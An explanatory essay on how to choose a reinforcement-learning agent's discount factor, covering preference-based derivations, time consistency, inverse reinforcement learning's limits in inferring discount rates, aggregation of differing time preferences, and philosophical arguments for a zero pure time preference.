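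- With probability p, A begins after a year's wait. Otherwise B begins now.
- With probability p, B begins after the same year's wait. Otherwise A begins now.

If waiting a year shrinks the difference between A and B to γ times its size, the gambles are equally good when pγ = 1 − p, so γ = (1 − p)/p. A designer who is indifferent at p = 0.5 has γ = 1 and doesn't mind which future is delayed. Indifference at p = 0.512 gives γ ≈ 0.953. The size of the difference between A and B cancels out, so the designer doesn't need to choose a reward function first, though the resulting γ still belongs with the reward function implied by the same preferences. In practice, few people can tell a 51.2% chance from an even one, and for an agent that acts every second, p would be indistinguishable from 0.5.

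Bowling and colleagues prove that if a designer's preferences satisfy five conditions, a procedure can construct both the reward function and the discount from those preferences. The reward function is then unique apart from its unit. One condition is that the designer can compare any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that writing down a reward function means accepting all five conditions, so a designer who thinks some goods are incomparable can't express that view in a reward function.

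### When preferences reduce to one factor

The formula assumes that a constant γ can describe the designer's preferences at all. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave conditions from which economists derive this kind of discounting. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical faults and restated the conditions for endless streams of outcomes. In words, they are roughly these:

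- The designer can rank any two streams, the rankings fit together, and small changes in outcomes don't make them jump.
- What happens in the first period matters.
- Trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.
- If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. This is *stationarity*.
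- Every stream is as good as some constant stream, and events in the very distant future have little effect on the ranking.

If all of these hold, there is exactly one discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and a scale of value that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

Rawat's summary lists impatience among Koopmans's assumptions, but Koopmans derived it, at least for broad classes of streams. The result depends largely on the need to compare endless streams. At γ = 1, a benefit of 1 every year and a benefit of 2 every year both add up to infinity, so their totals can't rank one above the other. A designer who accepts the conditions therefore accepts some discounting, perhaps without having judged that later outcomes matter less. The conditions don't determine how much discounting, since γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999999 both satisfy them.

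According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, stationarity is the condition that most often fails in practice, and it can fail for good reasons. Suppose a tutoring agent has a student with an exam at the end of February. It can give ten hours of help in February or twelve in March, and January is the same either way. The designer prefers the ten hours because help in March comes too late. Now suppose we remove January's outcome and move both options a month earlier, but keep the exam date the same. The designer would then prefer twelve hours in February to ten in January, a sensible change of preference that violates stationarity.

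Reasonable preferences can also violate the condition on trade-offs. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes having the same meal two nights in a row. Whether the diner would rather have pizza tonight and pasta tomorrow, or the reverse, depends on what's for dinner the day after.

Designers can often repair these failures by changing what they reward. They could reward the tutoring agent when the student passes, and include the exam date in the state. They could make the diner's reward depend on the previous meal. Whether a discount is right therefore depends on the reward function used with it.

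### A different factor for each state and action

Pitis asks how a rational designer must discount if the agent faces chance events and keeps making choices. The designer has preferences over *prospects*, each of which is a starting state plus a plan for what to do from there. Pitis assumes that how the agent reached the state matters only to the extent that the state records it, and adds seven axioms.

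Four of the conditions are standard for maximizing expected utility. Two prospects can't each be better than the other. If p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two prospects doesn't change which is better. And a small enough chance of any prospect, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

The other three concern time. Two plans that lead to the same course of events are equally good, even if they differ in what the agent would do in situations that never arise. If one plan is better than another just before the agent takes an action, given that it takes that action, then that plan is still better just after. As the agent follows one plan for more and more steps before switching to another, the value of doing so approaches the value of following the first plan forever.

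These axioms don't lead to a constant γ. They lead to

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)]

where U(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following some plan, E[U(s′)] is the expected value of following that plan from the next state, and the factor Γ can be different for every state and action. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. With 10 states and 2 actions, the designer may have to justify 20 factors instead of one.

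Pitis illustrates this with a walker on a cliff that has three parallel paths. Walking forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. The first column below gives the designer's values, and the second gives the best attempt to match them with γ = 0.9.

| Route | Designer's value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
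|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, then jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| High, then jump to middle and to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| One step along middle, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| One step along high, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The fixed-γ version gets the best routes right but reverses the last two, and changing γ doesn't fix this. Matching the five routes at the top requires the reward for each step on the middle path to be 10(1 − γ) higher than on the high path. Over an endless walk, that difference adds up to 10 points in the middle path's favor for any γ.

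Yet Pitis also proves that for *any* γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, there is a reward function that makes the designer's best policy optimal. It is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. In the cliff example, γ = 0 works. The reward for jumping from the middle path to the low one is then 80, against 70 for another step along the middle, so an agent that looks only at its next reward jumps at the right moment. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to calculate γ from how the agent ought to behave. The designer's ideal behavior is compatible with every γ below 1, since the reward function can make up the difference.

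But to write such a reward function, the designer must already know U*, which means having solved the whole problem in advance. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and real agents usually fall short of it. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. By the designer's standard, a walker on the high path should now stay there, for a value of 50. An agent using the rewards for γ = 0.9 would value staying at −30 and jumping to the middle path at −20, so it would jump. With the factors that Pitis gives, the result is worth −2 to the designer.

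### Discounting by date or by the agent's age

Strotz's result applies only when weights depend on delay, so a designer can also avoid it by basing weights on the calendar date. In Strotz's example, a glass of champagne on September 26 can keep the same weight as the day approaches if it matters because that day is the drinker's birthday, whereas a weight based on the number of days left would change.

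Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a general rule. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each later time are proportional to its original ones:

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every date t from k onward.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number αₖ doesn't change any choice. A designer can therefore assign almost any pattern of weights to future dates, and the agent will keep to its plans as long as it never shifts that pattern to later dates. This condition allows a fixed deadline but not one that keeps moving.

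This preserves both of the designer's answers. If year 0 has a weight of 1, year 1 has a weight of 0.909, and the weight falls by 3.4% a year after that, then at the start the agent values $100 now the same as $110 in one year or $150 in ten. In year five, it waits for the $107, as it planned.

But the agent goes through the steep first year only once. After that, it will give up $100 for anything above about $103.50 a year later, and a designer who still demands $110 will disagree with it. If the curve starts on the day the agent starts work, an agent switched on today will take $100 now over $107 next year, while a copy switched on a year ago by the same designer will wait for the $107. If the curve starts on a fixed calendar date, the copies will agree, but the designer has to explain why that date is special.

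*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which tests different discount functions on simulated agents, favors one that makes the agent more far-sighted as it ages. Whether that is desirable depends on the agent's job. It seems reasonable for an agent that looks after a forest, but odd for one that handles parking permits.

Two papers from February 2026 extend what agents can do with such curves. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) train agents to keep to the plan that was best at the start, under hyperbolic and other discount functions. With k = 1, the hyperbolic factor for one more step of delay rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. The agent's best action can therefore depend on how much time has passed as well as on its state. The agents in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*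 ignored elapsed time. Moghimi and colleagues took it into account and got better results on a simple task and on Atari video games.

Their exact method needs a known end date, because over an endless future the hyperbolic factor approaches 1 and repeated updates are no longer guaranteed to converge. For endless tasks, they have the agent follow the general curve up to a planning horizon and then switch to a constant factor, and they prove a limit on the resulting loss.

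*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on idealized agents to dated weights, but only if the weights shrink faster than they would under a constant discount factor. The results therefore don't cover curves that flatten out, which is the kind this designer's answers imply.

### What a designer can get from the method

Comparative judgments, such as "this agent should be more patient than that one", are hard to convert into a discount rate. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, calls one agent more patient than another if delays always reduce the value it places on a stream of payments by a smaller proportion. Take a stream that pays 100 now and 100 after ten steps, and delay the second payment by one step. An agent with γ = 0.9 loses 2.6% of the stream's value. An agent with γ = 0.5 loses only 0.05%, because it already gave the second payment almost no weight. By this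 definition, a higher γ doesn't always make an agent more patient when there are three or more periods. A designer should therefore specify the trade and the delay when describing how patient an agent should be.

With a reward function in place and a specific trade in mind, the formula gives a definite number. It also shows what else the designer has agreed to. If the reward is in dollars, each answer commits the designer to every amount in its row:

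| Answer given | Matches $100 now in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 in 1 year (γ ≈ 0.909) | $110 | $259 | $11,739 | $1.38 million |
| $150 in 10 years (γ ≈ 0.960) | $104 | $150 | $759 | $5,767 |

Few people who ask for an extra $10 to wait a year for $100 have considered that the same yearly rate makes $100 today worth more than a million dollars in a century. A designer who finds that absurd can instead calculate the rate from a judgment about the distant future. If $200 in a hundred years is as good as $100 now, γ is about 0.993 per year, and the designer should accept $100.70 next year in place of $100 today. If that seems too little, the designer has to revise one of the two judgments, and the formula doesn't determine which.

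## Inferring a rate from people's behaviour, and combining different people's rates

A designer whose own answers conflict could instead look at what people do. People trade the present against the future when they save for a pension, join a gym or put off seeing the dentist. The designer might hope to infer a discount factor from such choices and give it to the agent.

The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

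To infer a discount rate from people's behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how people turn rewards into choices. A common assumption is that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and do so less often when more is at stake. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the option's value after applying the discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often choose the factor beforehand and infer only the rewards.

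### Why behavior rarely fixes the discount factor

Suppose a student can go to a party tonight or study for an exam whose result arrives in a week. A step is one week, and nothing else matters to the student. Here are two students who differ both in patience and in how much they want to pass:

| | Patient student (γ = 0.9) | Impatient student (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the party | 15 | 15 |
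| Reward for passing | 20 | 36 |
| Value of studying, result in one week | 18 | 18 |
| Chance of studying | 95% | 95% |
| Value of studying, result in two weeks | 16.2 | 9 |
| Chance of studying | 77% | 0.2% |

With a one-week wait, the students behave identically and make the same mistakes, so an observer could watch them for years without learning which one cares more about the future. With a longer wait, the observer can tell them apart, but only by assuming that a later pass is worth as much to each student as an earlier one.

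Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this problem is general. Take any behavior in which every action has some chance of being chosen, any γ below 1, and any list of values v(s) for the states. Exactly one reward function fits all three:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the observed chance of action a in state s, and λ measures how noisy the person's choices are. With 10 states and 2 actions, the reward function contains 20 numbers and the behavior supplies only 10, so 10 remain undetermined even if the observer knows γ. Because the formula works for every γ below 1, behavior in a single environment can't rule out any of those values of γ. Pitis earlier proved the same for a designer's ideal behavior.

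### Data that can narrow it down

The rewards are easier to recover if the observer sees two people who want the same things but differ in patience. Suppose two students share a reward function, and the observer knows that their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. From how often each one studies, the observer works out that studying beats the party by 3 points for the patient student and loses by 5 for the impatient one. If p is the reward for the party and q the reward for passing, then

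0.9q − p = 3 and 0.5q − p = −5.

Subtracting gives 0.4q = 8, so q = 20 and p = 15. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, if the actions differ enough in where they lead, behavior under two known discount factors determines the reward function except for a constant added at every step.

But the proof assumes that the discount factors are known, when the designer wanted to find them. If the observer wrongly believes that the patient student's factor is 0.8, the same calculation gives q = 26.7 and p = 18.3, and these rewards fit both students perfectly.

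Yao and colleagues study experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. They show that a simple extension of a standard method can go wrong by assigning the same factor to several experts. This solution is degenerate because people with the same rewards and the same factor have the same best choices, so the experts' different choices can be explained only as ties between equally good options. The paper also shows that if another standard method uses the wrong factors, there may be no reward function that reproduces the experts' behavior, which reveals the mistake, or there may be exactly one, which may be the wrong one.

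More experts make discount factors easier to infer if each expert makes many different choices. Yao and colleagues tested three small simulated worlds, each with three experts, and tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination allowed any reward function to reproduce all three experts' behavior. With two experts in the simplest world, every pair of factors allowed a reward function that reproduced both experts' behavior, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions did badly on new tasks. One of their algorithms, which is not guaranteed to find the true factors, ranked the three experts correctly by patience in the simplest world but got their discount factors wrong.

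All of this depends on the experts having the same goals. A researcher can give two simulated experts the same reward function, but nobody can check that two real people share one.

### What economists have to assume

Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust explain that both fields use the same formula for choice probabilities but interpret it differently. Economists assume a person's choices look random because the person knows things the observer doesn't, such as being tired that evening. Both fields also face the problem that many reward functions explain the same behavior.

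Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) shows that to recover the rewards, an economist has to fix three things in advance: the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden influences on choice, and the rewards of one reference option. To estimate the discount factor as well, the economist needs a further assumption, such as an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some circumstance changes a person's prospects without changing what the options are worth in themselves.

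The exam date can play this role. Suppose results take one, two or three weeks in different terms, and assume that a pass is worth q whenever it comes. The advantage of studying over the party is then γq − p, γ²q − p or γ³q − p. For the patient student these come to 3, 1.2 and −0.42. The first extra week of waiting costs 1.8 points and the next costs 1.62, and the ratio of the two is the discount factor:

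γ = 1.62 / 1.8 = 0.9.

The observer didn't need to know p or q, but the inferred γ is very sensitive to the assumption that q stays the same. If a pass in the third term is really worth 20.5 to the student, the same calculation gives γ = 0.70. If it is worth 19, γ comes out at 1.3, which would mean that the student prefers to wait.

Magnac and Thesmar's own restriction applied to a quantity that mixes present and future rewards, so it is hard to judge whether the restriction holds in a given case. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020), put the restriction on present rewards alone, as in the exam example, and proved that this leaves a finite set of possible discount factors, which may contain more than one. For example, a person who is indifferent between 10 points now and the earlier path that pays 0, then 50, then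 −50 could have a γ of 0.28 or 0.72.

### When the assumed factor is slightly wrong

A roughly correct discount factor may not be enough to infer a suitable reward function from someone's behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that only the exact factor guarantees a reward function with the right optimal policies, but presumed that a small error would do little damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the damage from a small error isn't guaranteed to be small.

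The reason is a transformation called potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With discount factor γ, the bonus for arriving in a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only the starting state's Φ remains. The agent's choices can't affect that term, so its behavior stays the same and the observer can't detect the change.

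Now suppose the observer assumes a factor γ₁ and the person's true factor is γ₂. The terms no longer cancel under the true factor, and each arrival in a state leaves behind

(γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ.

If the factors are 0.991 and 0.990 and Φ is a million, that is 1,000 points per visit. A smaller error in the factor doesn't help, because the behavior doesn't limit the size of Φ. Skalse and Abate measure the gap between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the gap as large as about 0.5, at which point the inferred rewards are almost unrelated to the true ones. An error in the assumed noisiness of people's choices doesn't cause this problem.

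This is a worst case. An observer with good reason to think that rewards are modest in size can exclude a Φ of a million, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in a similar way. But the restriction comes from the observer's prior beliefs about what people want, and if those are wrong, it may exclude the true reward function.

### People whose discounting isn't constant

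So far the people in these examples have discounted at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to people who don't, such as hyperbolic discounters. In its example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30), and can go home at any point for 0. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

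Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What the person does depends on how they handle the conflict:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, buys the membership and goes home.
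- A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never buys.

All three have the same rewards and the same discount function. An observer who doesn't know a person's type could easily misread their behavior. For instance, the observer might conclude from the naive person's unused membership that they enjoy owning it and never meant to exercise.

Knowing the type and the discount function still isn't enough if a designer wants to learn what a person who discounts hyperbolically values and then build an agent that pursues it with a constant γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any environment whose episodes always end, for every reward function there is another that produces the same human behavior but a different best policy for the agent. The only exception is an agent whose γ equals the person's weight on a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym example, and even then the problem arises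 in some environments. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

### How people discount in experiments

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people about simple trades. Richard Thaler did so in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), asking how much money people would want later in place of $15 now. The formula from the previous section turns the median answers into rates:

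| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 7 months |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 3.7 years |

The rate falls steeply as the delay grows, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) cites many behavioral studies in which hyperbolic curves fit people's choices better than constant rates do.

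Studies agree much less about the size of the rate. Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue collected the published estimates in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002). The estimates ranged from below zero to thousands of percent a year, and later studies agreed no more closely than earlier ones. Part of the spread comes from the other reasons for discounting. A person who takes $15 now over $20 next month may doubt that the experimenter will pay, or may need the money for rent. A designer who wanted "the human discount rate" would need some view of the right rate to choose among these estimates.

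### Whether an agent should copy people's impatience

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what people do, and people often wish they did something else. The naive gym member wants to exercise when planning the month but wants to go home when standing at the door, and their behavior shows only which wish they acted on. Someone who asks a friend to come along to make skipping the gym harder doesn't regard their own impatience as good judgment. An agent that copied this person's discounting would also copy the impatience they are trying to overcome.

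The patient wish may not always be the true one. A person planning from a distance may be failing to imagine how unpleasant the exercise will be. People can also sound patient in a survey because their answers, unlike a choice at the gym door, have no consequences. A designer who discards people's choices as mistakes risks replacing their values with the designer's own.

These replies are somewhat persuasive for an agent that manages one person's own affairs, because that person gains or loses by waiting, but much less so for an agent whose decisions affect other people. We can learn something about how a hospital manager handles money from their credit card debt, but nothing about how much a scheduling agent should care about next year's patients.

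A behavioural discount rate is clearly useful for describing the person the agent is dealing with. Moore and colleagues consider an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy. The person discounts hyperbolically with parameter k and may settle for a nearby distraction, such as television, instead of the more valuable goal. At each step the app can stay silent or send a reminder that makes the person temporarily more farsighted. The app's model of its environment includes the person's k and how far away the goal is. The app has its own rewards and discount factor, and a very impatient user doesn't make the app impatient.

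Planning with a hyperbolic model is slow, so Moore and colleagues look for a constant factor to stand in for the person's k. They propose

γ = 1/(1 + k),

which matches the person's weight on a reward one step away and gives less weight to anything later. The app therefore never overestimates the person's patience. Under simplifying assumptions (predictable moves, and reminders that the app treats as fully effective), they prove that it never misses a reminder the person needs. The traditional substitute, γ = exp(−k), also has this property but produces more needless reminders.

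For example, suppose k = 1, television is worth 0.2 now, and the therapy goal is worth 1 after two steps. The person currently values the goal at 1/3, so they will pursue it without a reminder. With γ = 0.5, the app estimates this value as 0.25 and correctly sends no reminder. With γ = exp(−1), or about 0.37, the estimate is 0.14, so the app wrongly predicts that the person will choose television and sends an unnecessary reminder.

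In tests on 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states, an app using 1/(1 + k) did better than one with a hyperbolic model of the user, even though the users did discount hyperbolically. The apps had to learn how the environment worked as they went, and small errors in what they learned led the hyperbolic version to miss needed reminders. When the researchers gave it a correct model of the environment, it did as well as an app with complete information. The users were all simulated, so the tests are weak evidence of how real patients would respond. The method also assumes that the therapy goal it steers people toward is worth pursuing.

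### Two people with different rates

Most agents serve more than one person. Suppose an agent acts for two people who care equally about its work, one discounting at 1% a year and the other at 5%. The obvious compromise is to average the weights they give to each future date:

W(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.05t).

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Combined rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
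| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 2.96% |
| 50 years | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 1.48% |
| 200 years | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.00% |

The last column gives the rate at which the average weight is falling at that date. It starts near 3%, the midpoint of the two people's rates, and falls to 1%. After 200 years the impatient person has almost no weight left, so the patient person effectively sets the rate. Averaging over an uncertain hazard produced hyperbolic discounting by the same arithmetic. A designer who averaged the two rates and used 3% throughout would give a benefit in 200 years a weight of 0.0025, about 27 times smaller than the average of the two people's weights.

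The combined agent also changes its mind, although neither person does. Suppose the choice is between $100 in 50 years and $102 in 51 years. The patient person always prefers the $102, and the impatient person always prefers the $100. Today, the combined agent prefers the $102. In year 50, it averages again from that date and discounts the extra year by about 3%, so it takes the $100.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if people's discount factors differ at all, every way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement is either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. In the example, the combined curve would have to be exponential to be time-consistent, by Strotz's result, but a sum of two exponential curves with different rates is exponential only if one of them has zero weight.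 In earlier laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payment schedules on behalf of others. About three quarters of these planners were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

### Why the combined reward has to depend on history

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, brings the problem into reinforcement learning, where it affects even an agent with a single user who has two goals. The example is a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with γ = 0.5, since the pleasure of play is mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 with γ = 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

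| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and plans to start work the day after. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

To follow the best plan, the agent must remember whether it has already played. An ordinary reward function can't supply that memory, because it depends only on the current state and action, and here every day looks the same. Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. The theorem asks that the combined preferences maximize expected utility, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent between two options whenever every individual preference is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined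 value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. One step later, each individual value has shrunk by its own discount factor, while the combined value has to shrink by a single factor γ. So

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ,

which is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂ or one of the weights is zero.

In Pitis's solution, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. After a day of play, the procrastinator's weight on play falls to 0.5 and its weight on work to 0.9. Starting work now is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works. It needs to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

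For the two people above, this means fixing their averaged curve on the first day and never restarting it, much like following Lattimore and Hutter's rule for dated weights. The agent becomes consistent, but the impatient person loses influence over time, with 14% as much say as the patient one after 50 years and 2% after 100. If the impatient person is still alive and still wants things soon, they may reasonably object that they never agreed to have less say in the future just because they cared less about it at the start.

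A related problem, according to Pitis, is that a perfectly consistent agent carries out the wishes of whoever was there at the start, no matter how much people's preferences change later. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, so the procrastinator would play once every N days. Another, which Pitis calls *historical discounting*, is for the agent to shift gradually from old weights to current ones, at a speed set by a number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent follows the original weights forever, and at η = 0 it keeps no memory of them.

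Pitis tries this on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over the first ten days, from wanting to play now to wanting to play once every ten days. The last column shows how good the result is, judged by the procrastinator's tastes on the first day.

| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
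| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent loses only 3% of the value attainable under its first-day preferences and still adapts to its new ones. That is a good trade-off, but somebody also has to choose η, which means deciding how much the past should count.

None of these methods gives the designer a discount factor for the combined agent. Pitis's theorem determines how the weights change relative to one another but not the overall factor, and Pitis warns against adopting a value just because it seems to work. If everyone's rewards had the same factor, the relative weights would stay constant, so there would be no conflict to manage and an ordinary reward function would do. Pitis asks whether an "objective" time preference could serve as that shared factor. The agent would then overrule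 people's actual time preferences, and its designer would need an argument that some particular rate is the right one.

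## Whether the agent should discount at all

Many philosophers and some economists think the right pure time preference is zero. If they are correct, a designer could ignore questionnaires and behavioral data and set the discount rate ρ to 0, or only as high as the practical reasons for discounting require.

### The case for a zero rate

The argument has four premises:

1. A benefit matters because of what it does for the person who receives it.
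2. If two people are equally well off and equally certain to receive the same benefit, it does as much for the one who receives it later.
3. The date alone therefore doesn't make a benefit matter less.
4. Someone who chooses on behalf of other people should give equal weight to benefits that matter equally.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He may not have held this view consistently, since Beard and Kaczmarek quote another piece in which he wrote that the eventual death of everything has almost no present value "at compound discount".

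Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit defended the third premise in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine learning at 21 that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a rate of 1% a year, a death 2,000 years away has about two billionths of the weight of a death today, so Cleopatra's choice would have been easy to justify, though most people think it would have been wrong.

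Even a low discount rate makes the distant future nearly worthless. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that at 1% a year, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts for a billion years counts as less bad than one year of the same damage today. All the years after year 500 together have about two thirds of the weight of one year now.

A positive rate also favors some living people over others. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a policy that discounts people's lifetime welfare according to when they were born. At 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the policy gives the welfare of people over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's.

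### Equal value without equal concern

Most of the serious replies accept that later benefits are just as valuable and reject the fourth premise. Parents may favor their own children without thinking that other children matter less. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen extends this to whole generations. The next generation are the children of people alive now, and later generations are more distant relatives, so the present generation, as a group, may care more about the next one than about those that follow.

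According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Mogensen accepts that partiality depends on distance in the family tree, not distance in time. This makes partiality a poor basis for an agent's discount factor. If concern halves with each 25-year generation, the average discount rate is 2.8% a year, but that gives no reason to prefer helping someone in 2030 to helping the same person in 2040. Most agents work over seconds, days or months, and the argument supports no discount on that scale.

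Parfit accepted some partiality of this kind but thought it had limits. Concern for distant strangers should level off well above zero, whereas a constant discount rate keeps reducing it toward zero. Partiality is also a weak excuse for causing serious harm. A parent may buy shoes for their own child instead of for a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger's child to save money.

Beard and Kaczmarek add an argument for discounting based on fairness. Wealthy Victorians would have found it a heavy burden to help the poor of today, while today's billionaires could do so easily, and people in the future may be richer still. But this argument is a reason to expect more of richer people, whenever they live, so it would no longer support a discount if growth stopped.

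### How much the present would have to give up

A zero rate can require enormous sacrifices. Ramsey imagined a society that could eventually reach "Bliss", the highest attainable level of enjoyment, and derived a rule for how much it should save until then:

saving × value of an extra pound spent = Bliss − present enjoyment.

In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment a year. A family with an income of £500 that spends £200 enjoys 3 units, and spending an extra pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. The rule then requires the family to save £300, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

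Discounting reduces the sacrifice, but so does giving more weight to savers being poorer than the people they save for. The table shows how much a society should save if it lives entirely off capital that earns 4% a year forever. As in the Ramsey formula, η measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

| Pure time preference | Share of income saved, η = 2 | Share of income saved, η = 4 |
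|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 37.5% | 19% |
| 2% | 25% | 12.5% |

Raising η from 2 to 4 reduces saving by as much as adding a 2% time preference. Someone who finds a 50% savings rate absurd therefore doesn't have to conclude that later people count for less.

The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested another solution, in which each generation recognizes a duty to treat all generations equally but doesn't feel compelled to sacrifice itself completely. This supports a limit on sacrifice better than it supports a discount. At 2% a year, an injury in 300 years has a weight of about 0.0025, so an agent that discounts might not make even a cheap repair to a leaking waste store. Equal treatment with a limit on sacrifice would still require the repair.

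The people an agent works for may have to make these sacrifices, even though the agent doesn't. If it managed the money of Ramsey's family without discounting, it would make them live on £200. A designer could prevent this by limiting how much the agent may withhold from them, without changing how it values later years.

### Deferring to what people want

Another reply is that governments should follow their citizens' preferences, and citizens are impatient. Parfit answered that whether a government should obey the majority is a different question from whether the majority is right. Citizens deciding what rate to vote for can't settle the question by predicting their own votes. The policy also affects people not yet born, who have no vote.

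Deferring to people's impatience is more convincing when they bear the consequences themselves. One economist surveyed in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) favored some deference to people's own preferences because, in this economist's view, well-being consists in getting what you want.

### What the experts recommend

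In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists who had published on discounting what rates an international organization should use for public projects with effects over more than a century. They asked separately about pure time preference and the overall social discount rate, which can also reflect growth and other considerations. Nesje and colleagues later asked philosophers the same questions.

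| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who gave a pure time preference | 180 | 14 |
| Median pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Half-life at that rate | 139 years | 924 years |
| Median η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Median overall rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean overall rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |

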